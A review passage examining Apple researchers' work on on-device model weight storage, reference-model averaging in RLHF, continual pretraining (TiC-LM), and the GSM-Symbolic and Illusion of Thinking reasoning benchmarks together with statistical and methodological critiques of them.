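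Apple now uses flash to store model weights in a product. In June 2026, it described AFM 3 Core Advanced, a model for its own devices that keeps 20 billion weights in flash and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, observed the model's file reads, memory use and power use on a Mac and gives the same basic description.

Apple does not say that this work derives from *LLM in a flash*, despite the obvious resemblance. It credits Instruction-Following Pruning, which Hou, Chen and colleagues developed at Apple without Farajtabar or Mirzadeh (*Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2025). A small network reads the user's prompt and selects the units that the large model will use for the whole answer. A 9-billion-weight model using 3 billion of its weights beat an ordinary 3-billion-weight model by 8 points on coding and 5 on mathematics.

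*LLM in a flash* loads new weights for every token, which Apple considers too slow. AFM 3 Core Advanced instead selects its experts when it processes the prompt and changes them only occasionally while it generates text.

Hou and colleagues cite *ReLU Strikes Back* for the point that newer activation functions do not naturally produce sparsity. Alizadeh and colleagues thank Ruoming Pang and Chong Wang, two of the pruning paper's authors, for discussions, and suggest choosing weights according to the prompt as a future direction. The later team therefore probably knew the earlier work, but these links do not show that the product's design came from it.

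### Averaging fine-tuned models

Farajtabar and Mirzadeh's other papers from these years include two that bear on whether ideas from continual learning reached language models. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA*, changed one part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. A separate reward model, trained on people's choices between answers, scores each answer. To stop the language model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, the loss includes a penalty:

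loss = −reward + c × (divergence from a reference model)

Here c sets the strength of the penalty, and the reference is normally the model before this stage. Chegini and colleagues replaced this reference with the average of two models fine-tuned from the same starting point on the same data but with different random seeds.

Averaging two models makes sense only if the weights between them also work well, which is close to what linear mode connectivity means. The researchers made a similar measurement along the straight line between two fine-tuned models and found that the average reward was highest near the midpoint. But they do not use the term or cite the pair's 2020 paper. They justify averaging by saying that models fine-tuned from the same start often share a low-error region, and cite two papers by other groups. They may have got the idea through Mirzadeh and Farajtabar, but it was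 also available elsewhere.

SALSA's gains over standard training were modest. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, SALSA beat standard training in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, with win rates between 50.7% and 57.2% when ties count as half. Some of these leads could be chance. With Llama 2 on MT-Bench, SALSA won 29 comparisons, lost 21 and tied 110. Its 102 wins and 62 losses on Arena-Hard are more convincing. Standard training was also a weak baseline, since with Llama 2 it barely improved on the model it started from. The best evidence for averaging the two reference models is that a variant that kept them separate and averaged the penalties instead did no better than standard training.

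### Updating a model instead of retraining it

*TiC-LM* directly tests continual learning at a larger scale. An LLM has no information about events after its training data ends, and developers usually solve this by training a new model from scratch. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could keep updating the old one instead. They divided web pages into 114 monthly collections, from May 2013 to July 2024, and trained a model with 3 billion weights on them in chronological order. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart.

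The main defence against forgetting was replay. In the most successful version, half of each month's training tokens were new and the rest came equally from all earlier months. The table gives loss relative to a model trained from scratch on all the months, and lower is better. The last column gives accuracy on 22 general tasks after the final month.

| Method | Loss on older months | Loss on current month | General tasks |
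|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 49.6% |
| Falling learning rate | 0.058 | −0.002 | 48.8% |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 49.0% |
| Replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 50.1% |
| Replay and falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 49.3% |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 50.6% |

Lowering the learning rate from one task to the next was part of the 2020 recipe for small networks. It helped here too, but much less than replay. Li and colleagues credit their version of the schedule to 2024 work by Roth and colleagues. The schedule combined with replay did almost as well on older months as retraining did, and better on current ones. It used 440 billion training tokens, against 1.16 trillion for the seven retrained models, which is the reported 2.6-fold reduction in computation.

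The saving applies only if a developer needs an up-to-date model throughout the eleven years. The last of the seven retrained models was trained on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continually updated one, so a developer who needed a model only in July 2024 would have done better to train it from scratch then.

Replay also hurts performance where knowledge changes quickly. It made the model worse at predicting documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, because much of the replayed data was older than the library. But it helped with NumPy, a much older library, and with answers to mathematics questions.

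Models with lower loss did not reliably perform better on tasks. Adding the falling learning rate to replay reduced the loss on older months but also lowered accuracy on the general tasks. The final retrained model scored highest on those tasks despite its shorter training. Li and colleagues also wanted to measure accuracy on questions whose answers change over time, but the results at this scale were too noisy to use, so their tests of changing knowledge measure only how well the model predicts text.

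## Behavioural tests of reasoning: GSM-Symbolic and The Illusion of Thinking

GSM-Symbolic and The Illusion of Thinking test what models write rather than how they compute it. Both generate new problems from a rule, so a model is unlikely to have seen the exact problems in training. The forgetting studies similarly made new tasks by rotating or shuffling digits.

### Turning one question into fifty

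In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. In one question, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for a nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, bringing the total to 62 toys, so the tube held 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. The conference version, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), prints the template for this question. The numbers of blocks, animals and rings can each be between 5 and 100, the number of balls between 85 and 200, and the total between 100 and 500, as long as the four quantities add up to the total. For example, 40 blocks, 25 animals and 30 rings with a total of 200 toys give a new question whose answer is 200 − 95 = 105.

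The researchers made 50 variants of each question, 5,000 in all, and arranged them as 50 test sets of 100. They tested 25 models available in 2024, including 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion weights and four from OpenAI. Scores varied between sets even though the questions required the same steps. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Most models also did worse on the variants than on the original questions, which the researchers considered a possible sign of contamination.

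They then made the questions harder by adding clauses. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. The first added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which changes the answer to $24. The second takes 25% off any bill above $10, which changes the answer to $18.

In the last version, they added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

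| Model (2024) | Original questions | Variants | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

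Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. They hypothesise that current models cannot do this and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". They accept that this can involve matching fairly abstract patterns, not just memorising words. But their own results don't fully support so general a claim. Extra clauses made no real difference to o1-preview, the strongest model they tested, so the evidence against it comes almost entirely from problems containing irrelevant remarks.

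### How much of the fall is chance or arithmetic

Chance alone makes scores vary between test sets. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1% with a standard deviation of 3.0, so its scores varied less than this simple calculation predicts. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), an ICLR conference blog post. They also pointed out that the wider spread on harder questions is expected by chance as accuracy falls from near 100% towards 50%.

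They then tested whether each model's drop from the original questions to the variants was larger than chance would produce. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one, Llama3-8B, did significantly better. Other models may still have done worse, because a score of 88% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the test could easily miss a real drop of five points. When Ivanova and colleagues compared the models as a group, they found weak evidence of an overall decline.

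Two of their four significant results also rest on figures that look like copying errors. The *GSM-Symbolic* table gives the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B the same average and standard deviation on the variants, although the two differ by 13 points on the original questions. Gemma-7B, one of the three models that did significantly worse, has the same problem.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models instead of using the table. Their statistical model allows some questions to be harder than others. They found a significant change in eight of the 20, including the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-7B but not Gemma-7B itself.

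The variants also contain larger numbers. In the toy question, neither the original total of 62 nor the original answer of 14 falls within the template's ranges. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this question right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with ranges that include the original numbers. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall fall of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8B, the difference was under one point. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers tend to be larger across the whole set, and when they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of their eight models.

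Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that models can handle numbers of this size. They checked the equations that Gemma2-9B wrote in its answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a typical answer takes four equations, this difference would lower the score by about two points, but it fell by eight. Using a different method, Długosz and colleagues reach a similar result for Gemma2-9B, one of two models whose fall they could explain only by patterns learned in training. The arithmetic objection therefore holds for only some models.

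In the revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues also answer the objection about chance. They concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, and that they should have stated their own more clearly. But they hold "a fundamentally different philosophical view of reasoning", in which someone who understands a question should get it right whatever the people in it are called, and someone who doesn't should always get it wrong. Gemma2-9B, though, got some renamed questions right and others wrong after answering the original versions correctly.

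This is a better argument than the one from average scores. The open models always chose the most probable next token, so random word choice can't explain the difference, and the arithmetic was the same. Irrelevant wording therefore affects the answer, but the model may still be reasoning, because people also make careless mistakes on easy questions. The researchers believe such mistakes are very rare, but they did not test any people.

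### The irrelevant remarks

The statistical critics accept the largest effect, which is that models do worse when a question includes an irrelevant remark. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse in this case. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question first, without the remark, hardly helped in most cases.

The remaining objection is that some of the supposedly irrelevant remarks may be relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant remarks, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, of which 945 were usable. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. They then had GPT-5.5 remove every question whose remark might reasonably affect the answer, such as a note that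 some of a player's baskets were later reclassified as two-pointers. On the remaining 117 questions, accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o was in both studies, and the test used the version available in 2024, so its improvement must come from the choice of questions rather than from progress in the model. But the filter may have made the questions too easy. A remark that one language model labels ambiguous is likely to cause errors in others too, so removing such remarks could remove most of the errors whatever their cause. The labels from Claude Opus, the second judge, often differed from GPT-5.5's, though the fall in accuracy also disappeared with the questions Claude Opus selected.

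Ambiguous wording doesn't explain every failure from 2024 either. The kiwi question was clear, since small kiwis still count as kiwis. In another published example, o1-preview was asked what a shopper should pay now and told that prices were 10% lower last year, and it wrongly took 10% off. Without Apple's full set of questions, nobody can tell how many were this clear.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

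*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles instead of word problems. The researchers had compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but found the results hard to interpret. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while the models scored lower, possibly because the 2024 questions were in their training data. With puzzles, the researchers could set the difficulty and have a program check every move.

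| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space, never moving backwards | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there | 11 for N = 3 |
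| Blocks World | Restack N blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to N |

The main comparison used two pairs of models from around the start of 2025. One pair was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off. The other was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The researchers also tested the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1.

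The Illusion of Thinking found three ranges of difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero for both kinds of model. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, R1 succeeded in 18.2% of attempts with eight disks and almost none with nine.

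Claude's reasoning traces followed a similar pattern. With one to four disks, it often found the correct solution early and then considered wrong ones. With five to seven, correct solutions tended to come later, and with eight or more they hardly appeared.

Reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but shortened near the point where accuracy collapsed, although the models had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues see it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models use extra computation.

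They also put a method for solving the puzzle into the prompt, and the collapse came at about the same size. For Tower of Hanoi, the method was the standard recursive one, which determines every move:

1. Move the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, by the same method.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the other N − 1 disks on top of it, by the same method.

For Checker Jumping, the supplied method was a search that tries each legal move and backs up when it gets stuck. A model would still have to do the searching, so only the Tower of Hanoi test shows a failure to carry out known steps. The models had probably seen the Tower of Hanoi method many times in training, though, so supplying it may have added no new information.

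### Did the models run out of space?

Alex Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the tests confuse the ability to reason with the ability to write out the answer. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Shin (2025), in a journal-club post also titled *The Illusion of Thinking*, first treated the comment as research by Anthropic, then corrected this and called it satire. The comment's objections still need an answer.

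The first is that a long solution may not fit into a model's output. Ten disks take 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 62 tokens per move, which is ample for three small numbers and some punctuation. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which leaves fewer than two tokens per move, so no model could have written out the solution. The limit makes any result at 15 disks meaningless, but it can't explain a collapse at eight or nine. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first wrong move usually came within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves.

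However, small errors add up over a long solution. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It would complete 31 moves (five disks) in 73% of attempts, 127 moves (seven disks) in 28%, 255 moves (eight disks) in 8%, and 1,023 moves (ten disks) almost never. Because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, accuracy would seem to collapse even though the model's error rate per move stayed the same.

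Shojaee and colleagues answered a version of this objection by running R1 without random sampling, and it still collapsed, slightly earlier than with sampling. But this removes only the randomness in choosing tokens, and a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one.

They have better evidence from the shorter puzzles. Models mostly failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and a 1% error rate per move would spoil only about a tenth of those attempts. In one published trace with just two pairs, Claude rejected several legal moves, overlooked an illegal one and presented the result as correct. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had little practice with them. This supports Lawsen's point that the number of moves measures difficulty poorly, and the researchers now compare only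 different sizes of the same puzzle. Even within Tower of Hanoi, Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th move with twelve, which a constant error rate would not predict.

The reason the traces became shorter is less clear. Lawsen thinks the models detected that the full answer would be too long. According to The Decoder, a news site, a Spanish team repeated and extended the study and found that models' token use follows their internal estimate of whether a solution is possible. The team confirmed that performance drops sharply as puzzles grow, but attributed many of the failures to the design of the tasks and prompts. If these explanations are right, the models ended their attempts early, perhaps sensibly, and the shorter traces don't show a fundamental limit.

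### The impossible crossings

River Crossing had a plainer fault: the original study included puzzles with no solution, which models then failed. The boat held three people in all the larger puzzles, and a boat that size can't bring six or more pairs across under the rules.

The revised version of November 2025 keeps only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues explain that larger puzzles need a boat that holds four, which changes the puzzle's structure. They do not say outright that the larger puzzles in the earlier version were unsolvable. They say the change does not affect their findings because most models already failed at three pairs, which is correct for the collapse in accuracy. They also removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and added a Checker Jumping test in which models are given the solution method.

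Another common criticism was that a model could write a short program to solve these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this would test something else. They compare their experiment to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it instantly. In their view, tools make AI systems more helpful but do not improve their reasoning. This is a fair defence, but excluding tools limits what the results can show about AI systems in use, which often have them.

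### Reasoning models in 2026

The puzzle scores are for models from around the start of 2025, and most of the GSM-Symbolic scores are for models from 2024. Reasoning models have since become much better at mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus writes that they later won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt.

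This rules out a low limit on what such models can do. It also counts against the claim in *GSM-Symbolic* under that paper's own definition of reasoning. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the solution could not have been in the training data, and reaching it was a novel goal. *The Illusion of Thinking* suggested more cautiously that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Any such barriers lie well beyond grade-school arithmetic and small puzzles.

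The new results provide less evidence about consistency. A model that proves a hard theorem might still give different answers to two versions of an easy question, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tests only one part of this, on three models. A proof also doesn't show that a model can write out 1,023 moves in Tower of Hanoi without an error. A mathematician can discard approaches that fail, but one wrong move in the puzzle makes the whole attempt a failure. Pavlus considers the science of what these models are doing far from settled.

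Farajtabar, Mirzadeh and their co-authors have defended both papers in their revised versions. They let readers of *GSM-Symbolic* choose between their assumptions and those of Ivanova and colleagues. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they acknowledge that puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and may not represent reasoning that depends on knowledge of the world. Neither paper discusses risks from AI, and neither researcher appears to have publicly drawn a conclusion about them from the results.
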